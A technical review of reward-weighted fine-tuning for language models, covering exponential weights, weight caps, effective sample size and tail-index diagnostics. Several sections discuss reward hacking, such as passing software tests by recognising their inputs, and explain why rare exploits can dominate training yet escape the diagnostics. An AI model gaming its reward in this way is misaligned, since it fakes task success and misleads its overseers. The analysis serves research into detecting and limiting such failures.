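# Truncating heavy-tailed reward weights in fine-tuning, and which behaviours it reinforces

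## Fine-tuning on samples weighted by reward

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a model on its own output. The model generates many samples, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and supervised training then makes the samples more probable, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The methods began in robotics, and engineers now apply them to language models and image generators. In the best-known version, a sample's weight grows exponentially with its reward, so a few samples can account for most of a training update. Practitioners often cap the weights to keep training stable. Samples that reach the cap all get the same weight, though some may be the model's best so far and others may exploit a flaw in the scoring rule.

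### Policies, rewards and exploits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. In reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy if the whole response counts as one action. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to the model's probabilities. The base policy π0 generates the samples before the update, and the model in training, π, starts as a copy of it.

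The proxy reward r is the score used in training. It may come from a set of software tests or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. It is a proxy because it can differ from what the designers want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that a reward model only approximates people's preferences, and that a language model trained against it can exploit inputs that the reward model scores wrongly. An exploit is a behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and learning one is called reward hacking. For example, a program can pass software tests without solving the problem by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers.

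### Training by weighted likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to raise the average log-probability, or log-likelihood, of a set of responses. The weighted version multiplies each response's term by a reward weight w(y):

maximise the average of w(y) · log π(y) over samples y from π0

A sample with weight 3 has the same effect as three copies of itself, and a sample with weight 0 has no effect. With unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution, the new probability of each response y at the maximum is proportional to π0(y) · w(y). The choice of weights therefore determines the target distribution of training.

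### Where the exponential comes from

The obvious aim would be the highest expected reward. Korbak and colleagues explain why this goes wrong for a language model even when the reward is perfect: the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. They cite losses of fluency and diversity from this cause in translation, summarisation and dialogue. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

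KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For a given prompt, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where the temperature β is the price, in units of reward, of moving away from π0.

The best policy under this objective follows in a few lines of algebra. Define a candidate q by

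q(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(q(y)/π0(y)) + β · log Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in π0 cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = q, so q is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and q as the posterior.

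One way to train a model π to match q is to minimise KL(q ‖ π). Only the term −Σ q(y) · log π(y) depends on π. Since q = π0 · exp(r/β)/Z, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising the average of exp(r(y)/β) · log π(y) over samples from π0, which is weighted likelihood training with w = exp(r/β).

The ratio q(y)/π0(y) is called an importance weight, and it turns an average over samples from π0 into an average under q. Here the ratio equals exp(r/β)/Z, so the reward weight is the importance weight multiplied by Z. Z is constant for a single prompt, so it changes nothing there, but it varies across prompts. Most implementations in this family omit the division by Z, which gives prompts with a large Z more influence over the parameters that all prompts share.

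The derivation also switches the direction of the KL divergence. The objective J penalises KL(π ‖ q), while the fitting step minimises KL(q ‖ π). Both have the same solution if the model can represent q exactly. Otherwise, the fitting step especially penalises a model for giving little probability to responses that q weights heavily, including rare ones with high rewards.

Exponential weighting can make rare, high-reward responses much more likely. Suppose that 90 per cent of the base policy's responses to a prompt fail and earn reward 0, 9 per cent are competent and earn 1, and 1 per cent are unusual and earn 3. At β = 0.5 the weights are 1, about 7.4 and about 403, so the target q raises the probability of an unusual response from 1 per cent to 72 per cent. At β = 1 it rises to only 15 per cent. These results are the same whether the unusual responses are brilliant or fraudulent.

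### From robot arms to language models

Peters and Schaal (2007) introduced the method in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* to teach simulated robot arms to follow a path. They built on a framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that treats rewards as unnormalised probabilities and so needs them to be positive. Bounded rewards can be made positive by rescaling. For unbounded rewards, Peters and Schaal used an exponential transformation and let the algorithm adjust its sharpness during training, which made learning four times faster in a one-dimensional example. They chose the exponential partly because it was a convenient way to get positive weights, and the KL derivation gives it a firmer justification.

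Reward-weighted regression usually runs in rounds, each sampling from the latest policy and fitting a new one. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the rounds lead to an optimal policy when the policy can take any form, a condition that a neural network does not strictly meet. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) states that, in the ideal case, each round multiplies the previous policy by the exponentiated reward. Because these multiplications compound, two exact rounds at β = 1 in the example above end at the same 72 per cent as one round at β = 0.5. A higher temperature therefore does not by itself keep a long run close to the original model.

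*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the reward in the exponent with the advantage A, giving the weight exp(A/β). The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward expected in the same situation. Within one situation, subtracting the baseline only divides all the weights by a constant, but across situations it keeps an easy situation in which every action scores well from outweighing a hard one. On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, the method (AWR) reached an average return of 9,136, against 1,400 for reward-weighted regression. The baseline does not explain the whole gap, because AWR also reuses samples from earlier rounds, but removing the baseline alone noticeably hurt performance.

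Changing a response's weight from 2 to 200 can affect what a flexible model learns only where several responses to a prompt compete, or where prompts share parameters and training stops before the model has memorised its data. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) showed that if the training data contain only one action for each situation, AWR converges to copying that action with probability 1. This is because, when a prompt has a single response, giving that response probability 1 maximises the objective for any positive weight.

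Language-model versions tend to draw several responses per prompt. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses their mean reward as the baseline and penalises divergence from both the original reference model and the policy that generated the latest samples. The result is again weighted fine-tuning, with a weight equal to the exponentiated advantage multiplied by a factor that is smaller for responses that are less likely under the reference model than under the sampling policy.

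### Weighting by the reward itself, and filtering

The exponential is not compulsory. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, set w = r. Their method is offline: the base policy generates a fixed set of conversations once, and training never samples again. They start from the fact that the expected reward of a new policy π equals the average, over samples from π0, of r(y) · π(y)/π0(y). The inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, applied to the ratio π(y)/π0(y), then gives

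expected reward of π ≥ average of r(y) · log π(y) over samples from π0, plus a constant

provided no reward is negative. Raising the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for the left. The two sides are equal only at π = π0, and Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice, so the guarantee weakens as the model moves.

Linear weights are far milder than exponential ones. In the running example, they make the unusual responses count three times as much as the competent ones, compared with about 55 times for exponential weights at β = 0.5. A model that fits the linear weights perfectly gives the unusual responses 25 per cent of the probability. But linear weights depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 9 to every reward leaves exponential targets unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in Z, but it moves linear weights from a range of 0 to 1 to a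 range of 9 to 10, where they hardly distinguish good responses from bad. Mukherjee and colleagues raise the related problem that such a scale increases variance, and offer a second version that standardises the rewards. Standardised rewards can be negative, and the lower bound no longer holds.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out that exponential weights are never negative, so they make even a bad sample slightly more likely, whereas a negative weight makes it less likely. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for video generators, derives a signed weight from the exponential one by replacing exp(A/β) with its first-order approximation, 1 + A/β, and then dropping the constant. The approximation is good only while A is small compared with β. At A/β = 6, the exponential is 403 and the approximation is 7, so this step removes the extreme weights that a cap would otherwise have to limit.

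Filtered fine-tuning, the simplest member of the family, keeps the samples that pass some test and trains on them equally, so every weight is 1 or 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) places several well-known language-model methods in this category, including STaR and ReST. The ideal target is the base policy restricted to its successes. If a reward of 1 counts as a pass in the running example, the unusual responses end up with 10 per cent of the probability and the competent ones with 90, the same ratio as before training. According to *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025), fine-tuning on curated or filtered data is the predominant form of supervised fine-tuning for large language models, and it also maximises a lower bound on expected reward when rewards are sparse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*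 (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds that this bound loosens as the model departs from the policy that generated the data.

Graded weights may not beat a filter as reliably as the theory might suggest. Mukherjee and colleagues object that a threshold throws away information, and report large gains over methods that use one. He and colleagues compared their graded weights with fine-tuning on only the best of several samples, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On a summarisation task, the two methods had nearly equal win rates against reference answers, at 98.3 and 98.1 per cent. On a helpfulness task, graded weights led by 92.7 per cent to 88.3.

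### Capping the weight

Truncation replaces each weight w by min(w, C), where C is the cap. Peng et al. introduced it in AWR as an implementation detail, to prevent occasional very large weights from making gradients explode. Their experiments used C = 20 and β = 0.05. A weight exp(r/β) reaches the cap at r_C = β · log C, the capped reward level. With AWR's settings, this is an advantage of about 0.15, and every action with a larger advantage receives the same weight of 20. Their ablations remove the baseline, the reuse of old samples and the method of estimating returns, but keep the cap, so they do not isolate its effect. He et al. give the same reason for capping the product of their two factors.

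### The reward weight and the policy ratio

Another quantity in the same literature also goes by the name of importance weight, and algorithms often limit it too. The policy ratio is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It corrects for the model having changed since it generated the data, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, clips it to a narrow band around 1. The two numbers can differ completely for the same response:

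- With reward 2 and β = 0.5, its reward weight is exp(4), about 55, throughout training.
- If its probability has risen from 0.010 to 0.013 since sampling, its policy ratio is 1.3, whatever its reward.

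## Where heavy-tailed weights come from and how they are measured

The temperature β and the distribution of rewards among the base policy's samples both affect how extreme the reward weights in a batch become. The weight grows exponentially with the reward, so a batch with an ordinary spread of rewards can contain weights that differ by a factor of thousands.

The weights have a heavy upper tail when the probability that a weight w exceeds a large value x falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−1/k). The tail index k measures how heavy the tail is, with larger values meaning a heavier tail. The average of w^m is finite only if k is below 1/m, so the variance of the weights is infinite when k is at least 1/2, and their mean is infinite when k is at least 1.

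A companion measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that a batch is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

It equals n for n equal weights and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates.

### Exponential rewards

Suppose that the reward of a sampled response exceeds t with probability exp(−λt), for some fixed rate λ. This tail is light: at λ = 1, a reward above 20 turns up about twice in a billion samples. A weight exceeds x exactly when its reward exceeds β log x, so

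P(w > x) = exp(−λ · β log x) = x^(−λβ)

for every x above 1. The weights follow a power law with k = 1/(λβ). The target q is simple too. Multiplying the base policy's reward density by exp(r/β) gives another exponential distribution, with rate λ − 1/β. For λ = 1, where the base policy's mean reward is 1, the results are:

| β | Tail index k | Mean weight Z | Effective sample size as a share of a very large batch | Mean reward under the target |
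|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | falls slowly to 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | falls to 0 | no target exists |

The rewards are the same in every row. At β = 1, each extra unit of reward makes a response e times rarer and its weight e times larger. These effects cancel, so every level of reward contributes equally to Z, which grows without limit.

Statisticians use the same pair of distributions as a test case. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) draw samples from an exponential distribution with rate θ and reweight them towards one with rate 1. Here λ = θ and β = 1/(θ − 1), so k = 1 − 1/θ. They note that the variance is infinite whenever θ exceeds 2.

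### Gaussian rewards and long responses

If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the weights are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are Gaussian. All their moments are finite and their tail index is 0. For a reward with mean μ, the average of w is exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²) and the average of w² is exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²). In a large batch of n samples, therefore,

effective sample size / n → exp(−σ²/β²)

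If rewards under the base policy are Gaussian, the effective sample size is about 37 per cent of the batch at σ/β = 1, 2 per cent at σ/β = 2 and 0.01 per cent at σ/β = 3. The target's rewards are also Gaussian with the same standard deviation, but their mean is σ/β standard deviations higher. At σ/β = 3, only about 1 base sample in 740 reaches the target's mean reward, so almost the whole batch is irrelevant to the target.

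Length makes this worse. If a score is a sum of roughly independent contributions from each token, its variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the effective share of the batch falls exponentially. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a measured example from training a student model towards a sharpened distribution, in which probabilities are raised to the fourth power. When the student itself supplied the candidates, their log weights included the term 3 · log p, where p is the student's probability for the text. This is equivalent to an exponential weight with log p as the reward and β = 1/3. The term had a standard deviation of about 4.6 per token, so over a block of 64 tokens it differed between candidates by about 4.6 × √64 ≈ 37, which changes the weight by a factor of about 10^16.

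With 16 candidates per block, the effective sample size was 1 from the first block, which made the procedure equivalent to choosing a candidate at random. The procedure raised no error, and the training log contained no unusual values. Drawing candidates from a suitably sharpened student cancelled the term, and the effective sample size rose to 39 to 64 per cent of the number of candidates.

### Bounded rewards

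When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, the value in the AWR experiments, that limit is about 485 million, and the effective sample size can still vary widely. If rewards are spread evenly over the interval, the effective share of a large batch is 2β · tanh(1/(2β)), or 10 per cent at β = 0.05. If one response in a thousand earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the share is 0.1 per cent. In both cases the effective sample size is roughly the number of samples near the top of the range, so a bound on the reward helps only if the base policy reaches the bound reasonably often.

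### Rewards with tails heavier than exponential

Some distributions, including power laws and the lognormal, have tails that fall more slowly than any exponential. If rewards follow such a distribution, Z is infinite at every temperature β, because exp(t/β) eventually grows faster than the probability of a reward above t shrinks. The untruncated target distribution therefore does not exist.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) expresses Z as the moment generating function of the reward distribution (the average of exp(t · r)) evaluated at t = 1/β. The exact target is available only where this function is finite, so the method replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of base-policy responses that score lower. For continuous rewards, quantiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution, which gives Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1). Quantiles preserve the order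 of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them.

In practice Z is finite, because a language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so their rewards have a maximum. But if the rewards follow a heavy tail over a long range below that maximum, nearly all of Z comes from responses that no realistic batch contains. Estimates of Z then keep jumping as higher rewards are sampled, and a model trained on a batch fits the best samples in that batch instead of the theoretical target.

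### The share of the largest weight

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the gradients are only weakly correlated with the weights, the variance of the weighted average gradient is roughly the variance of a single sample's gradient divided by the effective sample size. In that case, a batch of 512 with an effective sample size of 5 gives a gradient about as noisy as an equally weighted batch of 5.

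A cruder check is the largest weight's share of the sum of all the weights. Vehtari and colleagues attribute it to Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis, who would consider a sample large enough if this share fell below a fixed threshold such as 0.01. A batch of 64 can't meet that threshold, because even equal weights give a share of 1/64, or about 0.016. The share also varies a lot between batches, even with many samples. Its advantage is that it identifies a particular response that someone can read.

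In the earlier example, 90 per cent of responses are failures, 9 per cent are competent and 1 per cent are unusual, with β = 0.5. A batch of 100 in these proportions has an effective sample size of 1.9, and its single unusual response holds 72 per cent of the total weight. But about 37 per cent of randomly sampled batches of 100 contain no unusual response. A batch with 91 failures and 9 competent responses has an effective sample size of 43. It looks more than twenty times better by this measure because it lacks the kind of response that matters most to the target.

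Capping the weights also raises the effective sample size. In the first batch, it rises from 1.9 to 32 with a cap of 20, and to 100 with a cap of 1, at which point the rewards no longer affect training. A high effective sample size after capping is therefore not evidence that the samples represent the target. Huang and colleagues cap their weights during training but compute the effective sample size from the uncapped ones.

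### The Hill estimator

The tail index has to be estimated from the largest weights in a sample. The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, takes the M largest weights and the next one down, u, as a threshold:

k (Hill) = average of log(w/u) over the M largest weights

For reward weights, log(w/u) is the difference between two rewards divided by β, so the estimate is the average amount by which the top rewards exceed the threshold reward, divided by β. Halving β doubles the estimate. For exponential rewards with rate λ, the average excess above any threshold is 1/λ, so the estimator recovers 1/(λβ) with a standard error of k/√M.

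For other rewards, the tail-index estimate can be misleading. When rewards are Gaussian and σ/β = 2, the weights have a true tail index of 0, but the top 300 of 10,000 samples give an estimate of about 0.77. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the weights have a maximum value, but the estimate is about 1.9 from the top 12 of 64 samples and about 0.3 from the top 300 of 10,000.

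The method fails for pass-or-fail rewards because there is no tail to fit. If 20 of 64 samples pass, the 12 largest weights are all equal and the estimate is 0. If 6 pass and β = 0.5, the estimate is 1. These estimates reflect the pass rate and the choice of M.

Published tail indices are not always comparable. Many authors report α = 1/k, for which smaller numbers mean heavier tails. Others apply the estimator to the rewards instead of the weights, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does when selecting among a model's responses. Light-tailed rewards can still produce heavy-tailed weights. For example, exponentially distributed rewards with rate λ have a tail index of 0, but their weights have k = 1/(λβ).

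### The generalized Pareto fit and k-hat

The Hill estimator assumes a pure power law above the threshold. A more flexible approach rests on a theorem from the 1970s: under conditions that most textbook distributions meet, the part of a distribution above a high threshold u is close to a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(w > u + y, given w > u) ≈ (1 + k · y/σ)^(−1/k)

where σ is now a scale parameter and k may be negative, which corresponds to a tail with an endpoint. The value of k that best fits the largest weights is called k-hat. For S samples, Vehtari and colleagues compute it as follows:

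1. Sort the weights and take the M largest, where M is the smaller of 0.2 · S and 3√S, rounded down. For S = 10,000, M is 300.
2. Set u to the largest weight below these M.
3. Fit k and σ to the M weights with an efficient approximate Bayesian method.
4. Pull the estimate towards 0.5 to steady it in small samples.
5. Warn the user if the result exceeds a threshold.

In an earlier version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) used theory and simulations to build a scale for interpreting the result. They compared raw weights, truncated weights and Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve.

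| k-hat | If the true k has this value | Behaviour in practice |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | the third moment is finite | all the methods are very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | the variance is finite | the error of raw weights grows sharply near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | the variance is infinite, the mean finite | smoothed weights remain useful; truncated weights become biased faster |
| 0.7 to 1 | the variance is infinite, the mean finite | estimates converge too slowly to be practical |
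| 1 and above | the mean is infinite | estimates barely improve with more samples |

The commonly used limit of 0.7 on the Pareto shape parameter k applies to smoothed weights. Raw weights need a lower limit, because their variance is infinite once k reaches 1/2.

In the 2024 version, the limit on k depends on the sample size. As a rule of thumb, a reliable smoothed estimate needs at least 10^(1/(1−k)) samples, which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at k = 0.7 and ten billion at k = 0.9. Equivalently, the largest acceptable k for S samples is 1 − 1/log10(S), which is 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000. Vehtari and colleagues keep the limit at 0.7 from about 2,000 samples onwards, because when k is above 0.7, bias dominates the error and is hard to detect.

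The advice has held up well in its original field, Bayesian statistics. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) ran 100 repetitions on each of 37 combinations of models and data sets, and concluded that Pareto smoothing can be trusted only when every k-hat is below 0.7.

Sets of weights with similar effective sample sizes can have very different values of k-hat. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the two measures on Gaussian examples with 1,000 samples and 1,000 random seeds. When they chose targets to keep the effective sample size near 90 per cent, k-hat was negative for targets much narrower than the sampling distribution and more likely to be between 0.5 and 0.7 for wider ones. Effective sample size describes how unequal the observed weights are, while k-hat, the estimated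 tail index, also relies on the shape of a fitted curve to guess at larger weights that have not yet appeared.

### Small batches and distant limits

Reinforcement learning on language models often draws between 8 and 64 responses per prompt. With 64 samples, the fit uses 12 points and the limit on k falls to 0.45. The 2017 version also pulls the estimate of k towards 0.5 with the weight of 10 observations, almost as much as the data, so a raw estimate of 1 becomes 0.77 and a raw estimate of 0 becomes 0.23. Even an efficient estimator has a standard error of about (1 + k)/√M, where M is the number of points in the fit. For k = 1/2 and M = 12, this is 0.43, or 0.24 after the estimate is pulled towards 0.5. One batch from a distribution with k = 1/2 may therefore look very stable while the next batch from the same distribution looks unusable.

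Pooling weights across prompts gives more data points but mixes different distributions. Two prompts with identical tails can differ in Z by a factor of a thousand, and the pooled weights then look heavy-tailed because of the difference between prompts. Dividing each prompt's weights by their average removes most of this effect, though the average is itself unreliable when the tail is heavy.

An upper bound on the weights may also be too large to matter in practice. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a distribution chosen to give bounded weights with finite variance. In 128 dimensions only a few samples had non-negligible weight, and in 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10^77. The theoretical k was negative throughout, but the estimate k-hat rose above 0.7, correctly indicating that the estimates were useless. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*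 (2026) reports a k-hat of 1.02 for weights whose mean is finite by construction, and interprets it as a sign of unreliable estimates rather than an infinite mean.

K-hat is best understood as a description of the weights within the sample's reach. That makes it useful for bounded rewards, but it cannot measure the size of the error. Vehtari and Bockting point out that the size of the error depends on where the tail ends, and that k-hat gives no information about an endpoint the sample has not reached.

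### Exploits that no sample contains

All of these diagnostics depend on which weights were drawn. Suppose the base policy produces an exploit with probability 1 in 100,000. The probability that 10,000 samples do not include it is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. If we add this exploit to the earlier example with a reward of 10, its weight at β = 0.5 is about 485 million, and the exact target gives it 99.9 per cent of the probability. Yet about nine batches in ten do not contain it, and their effective sample size is about 192 out of 10,000, compared with about 1 in the batches that do.

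Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution's tail can look thin in most samples when it is actually thick, but except with very small samples, they have not seen this in any simulation or application. Their applications mostly involve smooth distributions, where moderately large weights are a sign that larger ones exist. Some exploits may follow this pattern. For example, if a reward model overrates length, scores rise steadily as answers get longer. But a trick that makes every software test pass has no partial versions with moderately large weights, so a curve fitted to the weights of ordinary responses can't predict it.

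The chance of seeing this exploit grows at most in proportion to the number of samples. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300,000 samples, or 30 batches of 10,000. A long training run may well draw that many, so the exploit is likely to appear eventually, even if earlier diagnostics showed nothing unusual.

Evaluators who know which behaviour they are looking for can sample from a distribution that produces it more often, then correct for the difference with importance weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) did this for harmful responses. With 1,000 samples per query, its estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires a way to make the behaviour more common, which is hard to find for an exploit nobody has thought of.

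Tail indices also don't measure whether the extreme samples are good. Replacing a brilliant solution with a fraudulent one that has the same reward changes neither the weights nor any statistic computed from them. The diagnostics can show that one response controls the update, but judging whether it should requires examining the response itself.

### Measurements on language models

Most recent measurements on language models are of policy ratios. The same formulas apply to these ratios, but their extreme values have a different origin. They appear when two models, or two copies of one model, assign different probabilities to the same text.

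In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to evaluate new model configurations using logged responses from an old one. The logs contained Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users chat with anonymous models. Each response's weight was its probability under the new configuration divided by its probability under the old one.

| New configuration | Effective sample size, raw | k (Hill), raw | Effective sample size, stabilised |
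|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt | 26.2% | 0.9 | 99.0% |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 1.8 | 95.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 3.1 | 82.1% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 7.7 | 84.6% |

Landesberg and Narayan report α, and the table converts it to k. The first row should show 100 per cent, since the two configurations are identical. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that scoring a response after the fact did not reproduce the probabilities with which the model had generated it, because of tokenisation differences or randomness in the API. Part of the tail was therefore measurement error. Values of k above 1 would imply an infinite mean, but exact policy ratios average 1 when the old configuration can produce everything the new one can, so these values should be read as describing the finite sample.

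The stabilised weights came from a smoother function of a judge model's scores, and they had light tails by the Hill estimator too. But the resulting estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure both to the faulty probabilities and to poor coverage, because the old model seldom produced the kinds of response typical of the others. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge raised accuracy to 94 per cent. The experiment is the strongest evidence here that a high effective sample size doesn't prove estimates are reliable, since stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size but the estimates were still no better than guessing.

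Differences between software systems can create heavy tails even when the model is the same. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the log-odds that the sampling and training systems computed for about 12 million tokens. The largest gap was 2.13 in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the largest gap was 19.38, a factor of about 260 million in the odds. Such extreme cases were very rare, as the gaps at the 99.9th percentile were only 0.69 in the dense model and 2.04 in the mixture-of-experts model.

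*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the lognormal formula directly, using it to predict the effective sample size of token-level ratios while Qwen3 models trained on increasingly old samples. Prediction and measurement agreed at step 10, but the measured value fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than predicted. By step 40 of a run with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a Gaussian with the measured mean predicted that 28 per cent of tokens would have a ratio below 0.5, but only 11 per cent did. A few tokens had changed a lot while most had barely changed, and a formula based on a typical spread does not capture that pattern.

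Estimating the shape of a tail from model outputs is harder still. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tested whether the tail index of toxicity scores helps distinguish four language models once the means and tail sizes of their scores are known, and found that it added no information. Both families of scores failed the paper's protocol of five checks, fixed in advance, before reaching the comparison between models. These scores are not reward weights, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on a single fitted k.

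### Training rules driven by effective sample size

Several methods from 2026 use these statistics to control training. Huang and colleagues studied asynchronous training, in which one set of processors generates responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from an earlier version of the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with samples up to 10 updates old, and capped the policy ratio of each whole response at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the divergence between the sampling and training policies rose sharply and accuracy fell sharply.

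Their remedy shrinks the learning rate when the weights become concentrated:

learning rate = usual rate × √(current effective share / effective share with fresh samples)

The square root comes from a common rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. A second component subtracts a baseline chosen to minimise the variance of the gradient. The combined method, VCPO, roughly matched synchronous training at a lower cost:

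| Task | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

A policy that is changing too fast would produce both concentrated weights and a collapse, so the order of events does not by itself show that the weights caused the collapse. The ablations are better evidence. Adjusting the learning rate improved stability without the new baseline. Keeping the learning rate low throughout training avoided the worst failures, but it slowed learning and lowered final accuracy.

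P3O, the method in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026), uses the statistic to cap the token-level policy ratios. It computes their effective share e, which is between 0 and 1, and limits each ratio to at most e. It also penalises moving away from the sampling policy, with strength 1 − e. When the ratios are all 1, e is 1, so the cap has no effect and the penalty is zero.

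The results are mixed, and each configuration was run once. When Qwen3-8B-Base generated samples in a low-precision number format, the standard method, GRPO, peaked at a training reward of 0.54 and stayed below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. In another comparison, GRPO with its widest clipping range beat P3O on all five mathematics benchmarks when the models could write long answers.

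Two other runs failed because the effective sample size did not reflect a change in how tokens were sampled. Fakoor and colleagues had sampled less randomly than usual, but their software recorded the probabilities before that adjustment, so the ratios missed it too. P3O collapsed on both models they tested, as did GRPO. Fakoor and colleagues also warn that a finite batch can miss rare tokens with large ratios and so overstate the effective sample size, and they do not treat a high value as a guarantee that the two policies are close.

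*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises policy ratios to a power a between 0 and 1 instead of capping them. For each prompt, it uses the largest a that brings the effective sample size up to a chosen target. Applying the same power to a reward weight exp(r/β) would give exp(a · r/β). This would raise the temperature from β to β/a for that prompt, multiply the tail index by a and, unlike a cap, preserve the ranking of the best responses.

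*Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) builds the generalized Pareto distribution into the training objective for policy ratios to control the tail during the update instead of correcting the weights afterwards.

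## The bias and variance of truncated weights

Capping the weights lowers the variance of a weighted estimate, which is how much it changes from one batch to the next. It also adds bias, which is how far the estimate's average over many batches is from the right answer. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, worked out the size of both effects and showed that the cap should rise with the number of samples.

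### The two errors

Let h(y) be some property of a response, such as its length or its reward. We want to estimate the average of h under the target q, using n samples from the base policy π0. The plain estimate averages h(y) · w(y), where w is the importance weight q(y)/π0(y). It is unbiased but can have infinite variance. The truncated estimate replaces w with min(w, C). A reward weight is Z times as large as w, so the equivalent cap is C · Z.

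The cap affects only responses that the target makes more than C times as likely as the base policy does. The bias is therefore

bias = −Σ h(y) · (q(y) − C · π0(y)), summed over responses with q(y) > C · π0(y)

As C rises, fewer responses meet the condition, and the bias shrinks to zero as long as |h| has a finite average under q.

For the variance, Ionides uses the fact that a truncated weight exceeds neither C nor w, so its square is at most C · w. Averaging h² times this square over samples from π0 gives at most C times the average of h² under q, which leads to

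variance ≤ C · E_q[h²] / n

where E_q is the average under q. If C grows without limit but more slowly than n, both errors go to zero. This is true even when the raw weights have infinite variance, a case in which the plain estimate has no such guarantee.

A fixed cap meets only half of this condition. As the amount of data grows, the variance shrinks toward zero but the bias remains, so the estimate converges to a wrong value. The AWR experiments use a fixed cap of 20.

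### How fast the cap should grow

To find the best rate, Ionides assumes that h is bounded and that the weights have a power-law tail with an exponent α, which corresponds to a tail index of k = 1/(1 + α). When k is above 1/2, the two errors scale as

squared bias ∝ C^(2 − 2/k)  and  variance ∝ C^(2 − 1/k) / n

The squared bias and the variance balance when the cap C grows as n^(1/(1+α)), which is n^k. The largest of n sampled weights also grows as n^k, because about one sample in n exceeds that level. For a very heavy tail, the best cap is therefore near the largest weight usually found in a batch of n, and it trims little except unusually large weights.

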